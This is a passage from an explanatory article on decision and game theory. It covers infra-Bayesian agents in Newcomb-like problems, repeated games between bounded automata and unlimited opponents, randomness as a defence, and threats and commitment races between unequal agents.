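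Kosoy objected that a much stronger agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor couldn't be expected to get the first round right. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to. He suggested that the agent might practise on smaller problems while thinking, notice that deciding early helps when someone is trying to predict it, and decide before the predictor runs out of time.

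Kosoy then described a way for her agent to learn this. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and simulates it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that requires too much computation for the predictor, in which case the predictor may assume the worst. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it avoids such programs and one-boxes, the box will be full. This hypothesis guarantees the million, so the agent comes to one-box. A more detailed hypothesis might specify how the forecast depends on the agent's state. But if it doesn't also specify what that state will be, it guarantees only 1,000 dollars and doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

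This is a learned version of what proof-searching agents needed in the limited predictor problem, where they had to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to follow their reasoning. The agent must consider the side effects of its own calculations. It also needs many rounds, so this doesn't settle Demski's case, in which two parties meet once and have only read each other's code.

### The cost of caution

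If the agent's hypotheses allow a wide range of outcomes, its guarantees may be poor. Suppose one option yields an average reward somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and another between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent takes the second because its worst case is better, even if the first would actually yield 0.8 every time. It could do better only with a more specific hypothesis, such as "the first option yields at least 0.7 on average". If that hypothesis is true and on its list, the agent can learn to use it, so it stays cautious permanently only where it has no suitable hypothesis.

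Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) studies learning in repeated choices of this kind. Each option has a fixed set of possible distributions over outcomes, which the agent doesn't know at first. In every round, an adversary picks one distribution from the set for the option the agent chose. The paper gives a learning algorithm for certain families of hypotheses and proves an upper bound on its regret. It measures regret against the best guaranteed payoff, not against what the other options would have yielded. In the example above, an agent that averages 0.5 has no regret, though another option might have yielded 0.3 more in every round.

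Planning for the worst case is reasonable when the stronger party is hostile, and Kosoy notes that an agent that plans this way plays zero-sum games optimally. However, a predictor in Newcomb's problem isn't trying to hurt the agent, and the agent one-boxes only because its hypothesis rules out false forecasts. If the agent has only vague hypotheses about a helpful stronger party, it will ignore help it could have used. The learning guarantees also assume that early mistakes can be repaired, which an agent can't count on if it meets the predictor only once, with everything at stake.

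### Forecasts that the agent can never prove wrong

The unlimited reward works only if a false forecast has some chance of being exposed. *Belief functions and decision theory* gives an example with two transparent boxes. One always holds 1 dollar. The predictor puts 100 dollars in the other if it expects that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take only that box. Suppose the agent would do so, and would take both boxes if the second were empty, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both in either case. The predictor then leaves the second box empty and the agent takes both, as forecast. Because the agent never sees the box full, it can't prove the predictor wrong. Its worst case is 1 dollar, the same as if it always took both, so the theory gives it no reason to prefer the policy that could earn 100 dollars.

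A small chance of error removes the difficulty. If the predictor fills or empties the box wrongly 1 percent of the time, the agent sometimes sees a full box despite the false forecast, takes only that box and reaches Nirvana. The worst case then excludes the false forecast. The agent's policy is worth $0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 1 = 99.01$ dollars, while always taking both boxes is worth 2 dollars. If the reward for exposing a false forecast is infinite, any error rate above zero is enough. With an error rate of one in a million, a finite reward would have to be about 99 million dollars.

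Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if it doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. The method can also handle a perfect predictor when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. It fails when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a false forecast then keeps the agent out of that situation.

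Kosoy suggests that it might be acceptable for a fairness condition to exclude such problems. That condition would be stricter than Yudkowsky's, under which a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. The transparent-box problem with a perfect predictor seems to meet Yudkowsky's condition, so an agent that fails it has a real weakness by his standard.

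The agent could also add noise to its own acts, so that it occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. Suppose the predictor has to forecast the intention before it learns about the noise. If it falsely expected the agent to intend to take both boxes, it would fill the box in a noisy round, because it would expect the noise to make the agent take only one. The agent would then see the full box and intend to take one, which would expose the false forecast. Kosoy says this works but finds it a little hacky. Another fix gives infinitely small probabilities to situations that look impossible, but it makes the mathematics much harder.

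There is also a limit on how far ahead the predictor may look. It may fill the box on the condition that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not on the condition that the agent will one-box forever. Under the second condition, what is in the box now would depend on the agent's policy arbitrarily far in the future, and the proof that a best policy exists would fail.

Even if a problem can be represented correctly, an agent may not be able to discover that representation. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes its own solutions as "cheating, in a sense", because they give the agent the right hypothesis. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* treats the problems as repeated encounters instead. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a sufficient condition, again pseudocausality, for the agent's decisions to come close to the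 best ones.

### Computing the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to simulate the predictor, which is the main advantage for a bounded agent. The part of the environment it leaves open can be arbitrarily complex, or even uncomputable. But the agent still has to find the worst case for each policy. In the ten-step problem with $10^{308}$ policies, the table for Newcomb's problem would need one row for each policy and, with one environment for each forecast, the same number of columns. The update rule also requires the agent to know what it would have done on every branch it has left behind. *Belief functions and decision theory* treats this as a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

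One shortcut is the algorithm in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* for problems with a fixed number of steps, in which each act leads from one state to a set of possible distributions over the next state. Another is to merge detailed states into coarser ones. The agent can then leave the details unspecified and still have a guarantee for the original problem. Kosoy hopes that a logic built from infra-Bayesian hypotheses will be easier to compute with than ordinary logic, but she said in the interview that she and her colleagues had not proved anything about this.

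Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe their program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* as the first working implementation. It saves memory by storing only the corners of each set. For a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, for instance, it needs only the two endpoints, because the expected payoff changes in a straight line between them, so it is lowest at one end. Updating on observations creates no new corners, so the stored set doesn't grow.

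Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with open probabilities, and that it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. However, the agent is designed to do well on worst-case regret. The program also handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it doesn't yet show that these calculations are feasible over a long series of dependent choices.

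## Repeated games between a limited player and an unlimited one

An agent that plans for the worst case gets at least its security level. Whether a stronger player can hold it to that level depends on the game. Game theorists have studied this in repeated games, where two players meet repeatedly and each wants a high average payoff. They usually model the limited player as a small machine and put no limit on the other player's computation. In games of pure conflict, the small machine eventually gets no more than its security level unless it has enough randomness. In some other games, it does better than its unlimited opponent.

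### Strategies as small machines

The small machine is a finite automaton. Each state specifies an act, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's act. Once the starting state is fixed, the machine has a response to every possible history, so it is a complete strategy for the repeated game. A machine that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma until the other player defects, then defects forever, needs two states.

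The number of states measures how much of the past the machine can take into account. Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the smallest machine for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy might continue. Most strategies need far more states than any real player has. The number of strategies for a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

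A machine's size doesn't measure how hard it was to choose that machine. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, points out that a player may be able to compare strategies without limit and still have to play through a limited machine. The player then does the difficult thinking before the game starts, as with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs.

### Matching pennies against three states

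Suppose a machine with three states plays Matching Pennies against an unlimited player, who wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The machine shows heads in states 1 and 2 and tails in state 3. After a loss it moves to the next state, going from 3 back to 1, and after a win it stays where it is. The unlimited player knows that the machine has at most three states but doesn't know its rules. Play might go like this:

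| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine shows | H | H | T | T | T | H | H | T |
| Unlimited player shows | H | H | H | H | T | H | H | T |
| Unlimited player's payoff | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unlimited player first guesses that the machine always shows heads. In round 4 it guesses that the machine repeats heads, heads, tails, and loses again because the machine stays in state 3 after winning. From round 5 on, the unlimited player matches every coin, so the machine loses every round and repeats heads, heads, tails forever.

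The unlimited player can guarantee this by keeping a list of candidate machines. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to assign heads or tails to three states and $3^6 = 729$ possible transition rules, so there are 5,832 machines with a given starting state. Before each round, the unlimited player works out what each remaining candidate would show and goes with the majority. Every loss rules out at least half the list, so it can lose at most 12 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, its net gain is at least 976, or 0.976 per round.

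Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, prove the general result for repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The unlimited player has a strategy that drives the machine's long-run payoff down to its security level, whichever finite automaton it faces. Once the unlimited player can predict the machine's next act $a$, it chooses the reply $b$ that is worst for the machine. The machine's payoff $h(a,b)$ in that round is then at most

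$$\max_a \min_b h(a,b),$$

which is what the machine could have guaranteed by repeating its safest act.

In Matching Pennies this level is −1, because any single act loses to an opponent who foresees it. A player that tosses a fair coin every round averages 0 against any opponent. Choosing one machine at random before the game doesn't give the same protection, because the unlimited player's method works against every machine the player could choose.

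### Why the machine must be connected

In games that aren't zero-sum, Gilboa and Samet restrict the limited player to connected automata, which can get from any state to any other if the opponent plays suitable acts. They prove that the unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that is a best reply to every connected automaton the limited player might choose. The unlimited player can experiment until it understands the automaton, then steer the automaton into the best cycle it has found and keep it there. Because the payoff is a long-run average, a finite period of experimenting doesn't lower it.

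Some machines that aren't connected punish the experiment itself. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies "vengeful". In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. One machine always cooperates. Another cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The two look the same to a player who never defects, and the best replies to them conflict:

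| Unlimited player's strategy | Machine that always cooperates | Vengeful machine |
|---|---|---|
| Never defects | 3 | 3 |
| Defects once, then plays the best reply | 4 | 1 |

A player who never defects misses the payoff of 4, and one who defects to find out which machine it faces may be stuck with a payoff of 1. So no strategy is best against both machines, however much the player computes.

Fortnow and Whang allow such machines and weaken the standard instead. A strategy is eventually dominant if, against each machine, there is an initial "grace period" after which it does as well as any other strategy that made the same moves during that period. They prove that a computable strategy meets this standard against all finite automata. It first steers the machine into a connected group of states that the machine can't leave, then proceeds as Gilboa and Samet's player does. But a player who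 sets off the vengeful machine in round 1 and gets 1 forever also meets the standard, because it is compared only with strategies that also set off the machine.

### When the limited player comes out ahead

Gilboa and Samet found that a limited player can sometimes "blackmail" the unlimited one by exploiting its dominant strategy. Chicken shows how. Two drivers head towards each other, and each may dare or swerve. The limited player's payoff comes first in each cell:

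| | Unlimited player dares | Unlimited player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine dares** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Machine swerves** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The limited player chooses a machine that always dares and is trivially connected because it has only one state. The unlimited player experiments, learns that it cannot make the machine swerve, and swerves from then on. If learning this takes ten collisions, the machine averages 3.96 over 1,000 rounds and the unlimited player averages 0.99. In the long run, the machine gets 4 and the unlimited player gets 1, which is its security level.

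Swerving is the best reply to this machine, but the limited player chose the machine knowing that the unlimited player would swerve. If the limited player had expected its opponent to dare forever, it would have done better with a machine that swerves, and the unlimited player would have received 4. A dominant strategy is best when the other side's choice is held fixed, and a CDT agent also treats that choice as fixed when it takes both boxes. In both cases, this reasoning can leave the player much worse off if the other party has already acted on a forecast of it.

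A few more states allow finer demands. In Fortnow and Whang's Prisoner's Dilemma, consider a machine that alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as the other player always cooperates. If the other player defects in either of those two states, the machine defects for six rounds and then starts again. It has eight states and is connected. The unlimited player has three cycles to choose from:

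| Unlimited player's behaviour | Its payoffs in one cycle | Its average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Defects when the machine cooperates | 4, then 1 six times | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Cooperates, then defects when the machine defects | 3, 1, then 1 six times | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Its best reply is to accept 1.5 per round while the machine collects 3.5, although both could have had 3.

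The weaker player's advantage depends on its machine being fixed in advance. *Incentive constraints in games with bounded memory* (Monte 2014) replaces the automaton with a player that has limited memory but makes the best choice it can at every point, given its beliefs about what has happened so far. In the repeated coordination game Monte studies, the advantage disappears. The eight-state machine carries out its punishment automatically, but Monte's player would punish in each round only if it then found punishment worthwhile.

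Monte (2007), in *Reputation and Bounded Memory in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, applies the same idea to judging a track record with little memory. A policy maker receives reports from an adviser who either always tells the truth or has opposite interests, so a single lie reveals which type the adviser is. If the policy maker has too few memory states to count the truthful reports, the best strategy is to raise its opinion of the adviser after only some of them. This saves memory and also lengthens the test, which gives a dishonest adviser a reason to lie early.

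In a related game, the committed type of opponent acts at random with fixed probabilities, so no single act reveals the other type. A player with full memory would eventually learn which type it faces, but a player with limited memory who reconsiders at each step never fully learns, and an opponent with opposite interests can keep a false reputation indefinitely. Monte shows that limited memory alone doesn't explain this result, which doesn't occur when the player is a standard automaton with rules fixed in advance.

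### How much larger the opponent has to be

Gilboa and Samet's opponent has no limit at all. In the published version of his paper, Ben-Porath (1993) asks what a player gains from a machine that is larger but still finite. Let the smaller machine have $n$ states and the larger one $m(n)$, and let each player choose its machine at random if it likes. Ben-Porath proves that if

$$\frac{\ln m(n)}{n} \to 0,$$

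then as $n$ grows, the long-run payoffs in a repeated zero-sum game approach the value of the single game, which is what each player can guarantee by randomising. In Matching Pennies the value is 0. The condition holds if $m(n)$ is $n^2$, $n^{100}$ or any other polynomial, so an advantage of that size is worth nothing in the limit.

The smaller player's defence is simple. Before the game, it draws a random sequence of $n$ acts from its best mixed strategy, and its machine repeats that sequence forever, whatever the opponent does. The larger machine starts each repetition in one of its $m$ states, so it has at most $m$ different ways of playing against the sequence. Each way has only a tiny chance of doing well against a sequence drawn at random. In Matching Pennies, the chance that any of them wins an average of $\varepsilon$ or more per round is at most

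$$m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = n^2 = 10^8$, this is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The bound becomes useless only when the larger machine has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ states. An opponent with no limit would memorise the first 10,000 coins and win every round after that.

An exponential size advantage is enough to reverse the result. Ben-Porath shows that a machine can hold every $n$-state opponent down to the security level the opponent has with a single fixed act, provided the machine has at least $n$ times as many states as there are $n$-state machines. The larger machine contains a plan for beating each possible opponent and uses the early rounds to identify the one it faces. For the three-state machines above, this takes at most $3 \times 5{,}832 = 17{,}496$ states.

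The number of possible machines grows roughly as an exponential of $n \log n$. Neyman shows that the larger player needs fewer states if it guesses. Its machine guesses the opponent's next $n$ acts at random and replies to each guess with the act that would hurt the opponent most. If a guess is wrong, it starts a new sequence. If all $n$ are right, the opponent must have returned to an earlier state, since it has only $n$ states. The larger machine then guesses where the repetition began and jumps back to that point in its own plan. If it is right again, both machines repeat the same winning cycle forever.

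With two acts, an attempt succeeds with probability at least $1/(n\,2^n)$. For $n = 10$ that is one in 10,240, and a machine with about 512,000 states has room for enough attempts to keep its overall chance of failure below 1 percent. Listing every ten-state machine would take about $10^{24}$ states. In general, $e^{Kn}$ states are enough for the larger machine, for some constant $K$ above the natural logarithm of the number of acts. In Matching Pennies, its size has to grow a little faster than $2^n$.

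Neyman leaves open what happens when the larger machine grows exponentially but more slowly than this. He conjectures that the payoff changes smoothly with the growth rate, except perhaps at one critical rate. A limited player's practical difficulty is knowing which side of the threshold its opponent is on. Each state added to the smaller machine roughly doubles the size the larger machine needs for this construction, so a modest increase in the limited player's memory offsets a large increase in its opponent's.

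### What the best reply costs

An unlimited player may have to spend a long time learning before its dominant strategy works well. Fortnow and Whang count the rounds this takes as well as the computing time, because a program whose time limit is polynomial in the round number can get around that limit. It can play simply for an exponential number of rounds, after which the limit allows it exponential computing time.

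The number of rounds depends on whether the machine can reward or punish earlier play. It can't in Matching Pennies, because a player who predicts the next coin gets 1 whatever the coin is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player can get up to 4 if the machine cooperates but at most 1 if it defects.

| Opponent's strategies | Matching Pennies | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | A polynomial-time strategy is dominant and needs a polynomial number of rounds | A computable strategy is eventually dominant, but some machines make it wait exponentially long |
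| Polynomial-time programs | A computable strategy is dominant | Some programs have no best reply; others have one that no program can follow |

The polynomial strategy for Matching Pennies plays a test sequence and uses the machine's responses to guess which state the machine has reached, without listing every machine. For each set of responses, it builds a continuation that has won every round so far. If that continuation later loses, two different states must have given the same responses, so the strategy adds the continuation to the test sequence to tell them apart. A machine with $n$ states has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of states, so this happens at most that many times, which is three for the three-state machine. Once a winning run is long enough, the strategy finds the cycle in it and repeats that cycle forever. If $n$ is unknown, the strategy starts with a guess of 2 and doubles it whenever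 the responses show that it was too low.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small machine can act as a combination lock. It defects until the other player has entered a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. A machine with 21 states can have a 20-move combination, of which there are $2^{20}$, or about a million. Whatever order the unlimited player tries them in, some lock will stay closed for the first million rounds, and the player will get at most 1 per round instead of 4 during that time. More computing power doesn't help, because the machine's past moves don't reveal the combination, though an opponent that had read the machine's code could open the lock in 20 rounds.

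Polynomial-time opponents can be even harder to beat. In Matching Pennies, the unlimited player can go through a list of all polynomial-time strategies, assuming the opponent is using the current one and moving to the next after each loss. It loses only finitely many times, but the opponent's strategy may be very far down the list.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one polynomial-time strategy offers a reward that grows while the other player waits, and gives it only once that player stops waiting. The other player always does better by waiting a little longer but earns nothing by waiting forever, so it has no best reply. Another strategy checks every possible program in turn to see whether it would have made a certain move that the other player made earlier. When a program would have, the strategy defects for about as long as the game has lasted so far. Any computable player is running one of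 those programs, so it sets off these defections again and again, and each time its average payoff falls to 2.5 or less. A player who could always do the opposite of what each program would have done could average 4, but by the usual diagonal argument no program can play that way.

In these last examples, the weaker player must give up most of its own payoff to punish the stronger one. The examples show that more computing power doesn't guarantee a good reply in every game, but a limited player that wants a high payoff would rarely play this way.

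### Randomness as a defence

A player can break even on average in Matching Pennies by tossing a fair coin every round, which takes $n$ random bits for $n$ rounds. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if the player has fewer than $(1-\gamma)n$ bits, an unlimited opponent who knows the player's program but not its coin tosses can win an average of at least $\gamma$ per round.

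The opponent lists every sequence of tosses the player might have had and works out what the program would show for each. In each round it plays against the move that most of the remaining sequences produce, then crosses off the sequences that don't fit what it saw. If the remaining sequences are evenly split, the opponent expects to gain nothing from the round but learns one bit, and if they all agree, it wins for certain but learns nothing. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the expected winnings and the information gained always add up to at least 1 per round. If the player has just under 80 random bits for 100 rounds, the opponent can therefore gain about 20.

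The player can't do better by using biased coins to spread its randomness over more rounds. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the bound to strategies with any distribution of acts, measuring randomness by entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time has about 0.971 bits of entropy per toss, so the bound implies that a player using it loses at least 0.029 per round. The player actually loses 0.2 per round, because the opponent can show heads every time. If the player instead tosses a fair coin in 97.1 percent of rounds and plays predictably in the rest, it uses the same amount of randomness and loses only 0.029 per round.

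The opponent's method takes so much computation that weaker opponents may not be able to use it. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, a player can use one to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time opponent can tell from real coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow prove that two players limited to polynomial time can come close to equilibrium in an $n$-round game with only $n^\delta$ random bits each, for any $\delta$ above zero, if and only if one-way functions exist. With $\delta = 1/2$, for instance, the number of bits grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

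Stretching doesn't work against an unlimited opponent. If a player stretches a 1,000-bit seed over a million rounds, the opponent can check all $2^{1000}$ seeds against the coins played so far and win at least 0.999 per round on average. A limited player that doesn't know how strong its opponent is should use fresh physical randomness in every round, if it can.

Only the stronger player can replace randomness with longer computation. Under some further assumptions about computational difficulty, Budinich and Fortnow find that a player can manage with a number of random bits proportional to $\log n$ if it can compute for much longer than its opponent. For games between automata, Neyman shows that a player whose automaton is sufficiently larger than its opponent's needs no randomness, because some fixed sequence of actions secures nearly the value of the game.

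Randomness also doesn't protect a player that uses it badly. Fortnow and Whang describe a coin-tossing automaton against which the opponent can get an average payoff as close to 1 as it likes in Matching Pennies. The opponent has no best reply, because it can always do slightly better by waiting longer before it changes its play.

### Meeting only once

In a single round of Matching Pennies, one fair, secret random bit guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent. A limited player needs a large supply of randomness only when the game is repeated, so it can easily use this defence against a stronger player it meets once. Randomising helps against an opponent who wants to outguess the player, but it can lose money in Newcomb's problem.

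An unlimited opponent's advantage in these games comes mostly from what it learns as it plays. In a single encounter it has no earlier moves to learn from. If it also knows nothing else about the limited player, its computing power doesn't help, and a deterministic act may be as good as a random one. But a predictor that has read the player's program already knows what the unlimited player has to learn by experimenting. It can therefore hold a deterministic player to its security level in the first round of a zero-sum game.

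The limited player's advantage in Chicken also depends on what its opponent knows. The machine that always dares gets 4 in a single encounter if its opponent has already seen the program and chooses the best reply. If the opponent hasn't seen it and dares too, both get 0. Ten such collisions lowered the machine's average over 1,000 rounds by only 0.04, but one collision in a single encounter leaves it with 0. A player that meets its opponent only once therefore has to make its commitment known beforehand. The eight-state machine can't be used in a single encounter, because its only threat is to defect in later rounds.

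## Commitments and threats between unequal agents

An agent that meets a stronger opponent only once can't build a reputation and may have no chance to announce a commitment. But if the opponent predicts the agent's response before acting, that response can influence the opponent as if the agent had announced it. A weak agent can sometimes use this to avoid a threat, but it has much more trouble using it to obtain good treatment.

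### When refusal prevents a threat

Suppose a predictor can demand 10 dollars from an agent and threaten to destroy 100 dollars' worth of its property if it refuses. Destroying the property costs the predictor 5 dollars, and the predictor always carries out a threat that the agent has refused. The predictor's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Agent would give in | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
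| **Predictor threatens** | 10, −10 | −5, −100 |
| **Predictor does nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The predictor gains from the threat only if the agent gives in. It makes no threat when it foresees a refusal, so an agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, while one that gives in loses 10 dollars. Once threatened, a CDT agent pays the 10 dollars to avoid losing 100. The predictor foresees this, so it makes the threat. An updateless agent refuses, as it does in XOR blackmail. Limited computing power doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage here, because "refuse every threat" is a one-line rule and very easy to predict.

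Refusal protects the agent only if the prediction is accurate enough. Suppose the predictor threatens whenever it expects the agent to give in, and is right with probability $a$ whatever the agent's policy. An agent that refuses loses $100(1-a)$ on average, and one that gives in loses $10a$. Refusing is better if $a$ is above 10/11 (about 0.91). If the prediction is no better than a guess, the predictor can rely only on how often agents in general give in. It then gains on average by threatening if more than a third of them do, and a single agent's refusal doesn't affect whether that agent is threatened.

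Carrying out the threat must also leave the predictor worse off. A reader of Mikhail Samin's post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a lender who says "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The lender would rather repossess the house than leave the loan unpaid, so it will repossess even if it foresees a refusal. A borrower who treats this as a threat to ignore will lose the house.

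Some parties may make threats regardless of how they predict the agent will respond. Let $c$ be the fraction that do, and suppose the rest predict accurately and threaten only agents that will give in. An agent that always refuses then loses $100c$ on average, and one that always gives in loses 10, so refusing is better if $c$ is below 0.1. This calculation assumes that $c$ is fixed. If parties commit to threatening because they expect agents to give in, a policy of refusing lowers $c$, which makes refusing more attractive.

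Another reader pointed out that a driver swerves when a boulder rolls towards the car, so a threatener has a reason to resemble a boulder. Samin answers that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody created expecting drivers to swerve. A weak agent may be unable to tell which kind it faces if a stronger party has hidden where the boulder came from.

### Giving in some of the time

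An agent that always refuses does badly when a threat arrives anyway. Samin proposes giving in just rarely enough to make the threat unprofitable. Let $f$ be what the other party would get from a fair deal, $G$ what it gets if the threat works, and $C$ what it loses if the threat fails. The agent gives in with a probability $p$ that satisfies

$$pG - (1-p)C < f, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{f+C}{G+C}.$$

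Samin takes the main example from a story by Yudkowsky. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. An agent that considers 5 dollars fair accepts an offer of 4 dollars with a probability just below 5/6, and an offer of 1 dollar with a probability just below 5/9. Either way, the proposer averages slightly less than 5 dollars, so it would have done better to offer an even split. Rejecting everything under 5 dollars would also discourage unfair offers, but the agent would get nothing whenever it received one.

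In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash has a payoff of −100, the fair payoff is 2, and a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other does. An agent that swerves 97 percent of the time against such a driver keeps the driver's average payoff to 1.85, just below the fair payoff. With the payoffs in the table above, the fair payoff is 0, and the agent must give in less than a third of the time to keep the other side's average below it.

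A much stronger opponent can defeat this method in two ways. If it can foresee the agent's random choice, it will threaten only when the agent is about to give in, so the agent needs a source of randomness that the opponent can't predict. The opponent can also mislead the agent about its own payoffs. Suppose the agent believes destroying the property would cost the opponent 20 dollars, when the real cost is 5. The agent will then give in almost two thirds of the time, and the threat will earn the opponent about 5 dollars on average. Samin advises an agent not to give in at all if it knows nothing about the opponent's payoffs.

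A proposer could also exploit the rule if it can improve its offer. It could demand 9 of the 10 dollars, succeed about half the time, and settle for 5 when it fails, for an average of 7. Samin suggests that the agent reject early offers, explain its rule, and randomise only over the final offer. But a proposer may have an honest reason to improve its offer, such as learning that its alternatives were worse than it thought. A reader saw no way to allow for such cases without making the agent exploitable.

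### The race to commit first

If some agents yield to commitments, others gain by committing early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how an agent that considers only the expected consequences of its acts, and ignores how its situation arose, will threaten anyone likely to give in and will itself give in to a credible threat. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver finds out in time to swerve.

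Which agent moves first depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. If a fast agent works out a slow agent's commitment before choosing, the fast agent has moved second and must adapt to that commitment. The slow agent can't work out the fast agent's choice, so that choice can't influence it. The fast agent can avoid this disadvantage only by committing before it uses its information, so both agents have a reason to commit early.

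The earlier payoffs for Chicken (4 for daring while the other swerves, 1 for the one who swerves, 3 each if both swerve, 0 if both dare) show what can go wrong. Suppose each agent may either commit to daring at once or wait and see, swerving if it waits. Let $r$ be an agent's credence that the other will commit without looking. It expects

$$4(1-r) \text{ from committing} \quad\text{and}\quad 3(1-r) + r = 3 - 2r \text{ from waiting}.$$

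Committing looks better if $r$ is below one half. If both agents put $r$ at 0.3, each expects 2.8 from committing and 2.4 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

Two agents can also come into conflict when both are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines one agent that punishes anybody who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other agent uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. Suppose two parties divide 100 dollars, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party 66.67 and the second 33.33, which is two thirds of each side's maximum. If each party has committed to the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to 116.67 dollars.

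One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters and make better commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* answers that agents do better as a group if they learn more before committing, but each does better individually by committing sooner, when it knows less. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad the resolution hadn't been binding.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents need not hurry to commit. An agent can think about bargaining for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to follow. The first deadline hardly affects an agent that is too weak to simulate its opponent. The second is tighter for the stronger party, because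 a weak opponent will soon be unable to follow its reasoning.

The post also proposes a way to limit the damage when demands overlap. Each side demands a percentage $d$ of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remaining $100-d$. It then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of $d$. If both demand the same $d$ above 50, each ends up with a share $x$ such that

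$$x = (100-d) - \tfrac12(d-x), \quad\text{so}\quad x = 200 - 3d.$$

If both demand 51 percent, each gets 47 percent, so only 6 percent of the pie is lost. If both demand 60 percent, each gets only 20 percent. The additional punishment is meant to discourage a party from demanding 70 percent in the hope that the other has asked for only 30.

Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent seems to do better if it makes an exception for opponents that committed without foreseeing that exception, because yielding to them can't have encouraged them to commit. But then committing blindly becomes advantageous again. A much weaker opponent fits the exception well, because it often can't foresee what a stronger agent will do.

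A commenter replied that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible, even if the agent that made it can no longer decide anything. If unfair agents often turned themselves into "rocks" that issue ultimatums, other agents would learn to suspect every rock and refuse. The post's author thought refusal might deter even a simpler mind, if the stronger agent's decisions rest on algorithms simple enough for the weaker one to imagine. To deter weak opponents, a strong agent should therefore keep its rule for refusing simple.

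### Why choosing a policy early doesn't end the race

An updateless agent doesn't yield just because it has learned of a commitment, but its own policy can cause a collision. The two drivers who put $r$ at 0.3 may be updateless. Daring is the best policy given their early beliefs, and each driver sticks to it even after learning that the other has also chosen it. If both had started with $r$ at 0.6, they would have expected 1.8 from waiting and 1.6 from committing, so neither would have committed.

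Soto's argument that there is no general rule for when to fix a policy applies here too. Letting an act depend on what the opponent does helps the agent avoid a crash but also lets the opponent steer the agent.

As its defenders reply, an updateless agent can still learn, but its earlier self has to decide which facts should matter. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni similarly argues that conditional commitments can allow for obvious contingencies, but that each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decision depends on the other's. DiGiovanni adds that a conflict that harms everyone involved may still have looked worth risking beforehand, as it did to the two drivers.

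Both sides of a threat can use the same reasoning. The target wants to refuse no matter what the threatener does, so that the threatener gives up, and the threatener wants to threaten no matter what the target does, so that the target gives in. A reader of Samin's post argued that something else must break this symmetry. For example, targets might cooperate against threateners, but other factors might favour the threateners. A predictor that checks how the agent would respond before threatening has already made its act depend on that response, which it could avoid by choosing not to check.

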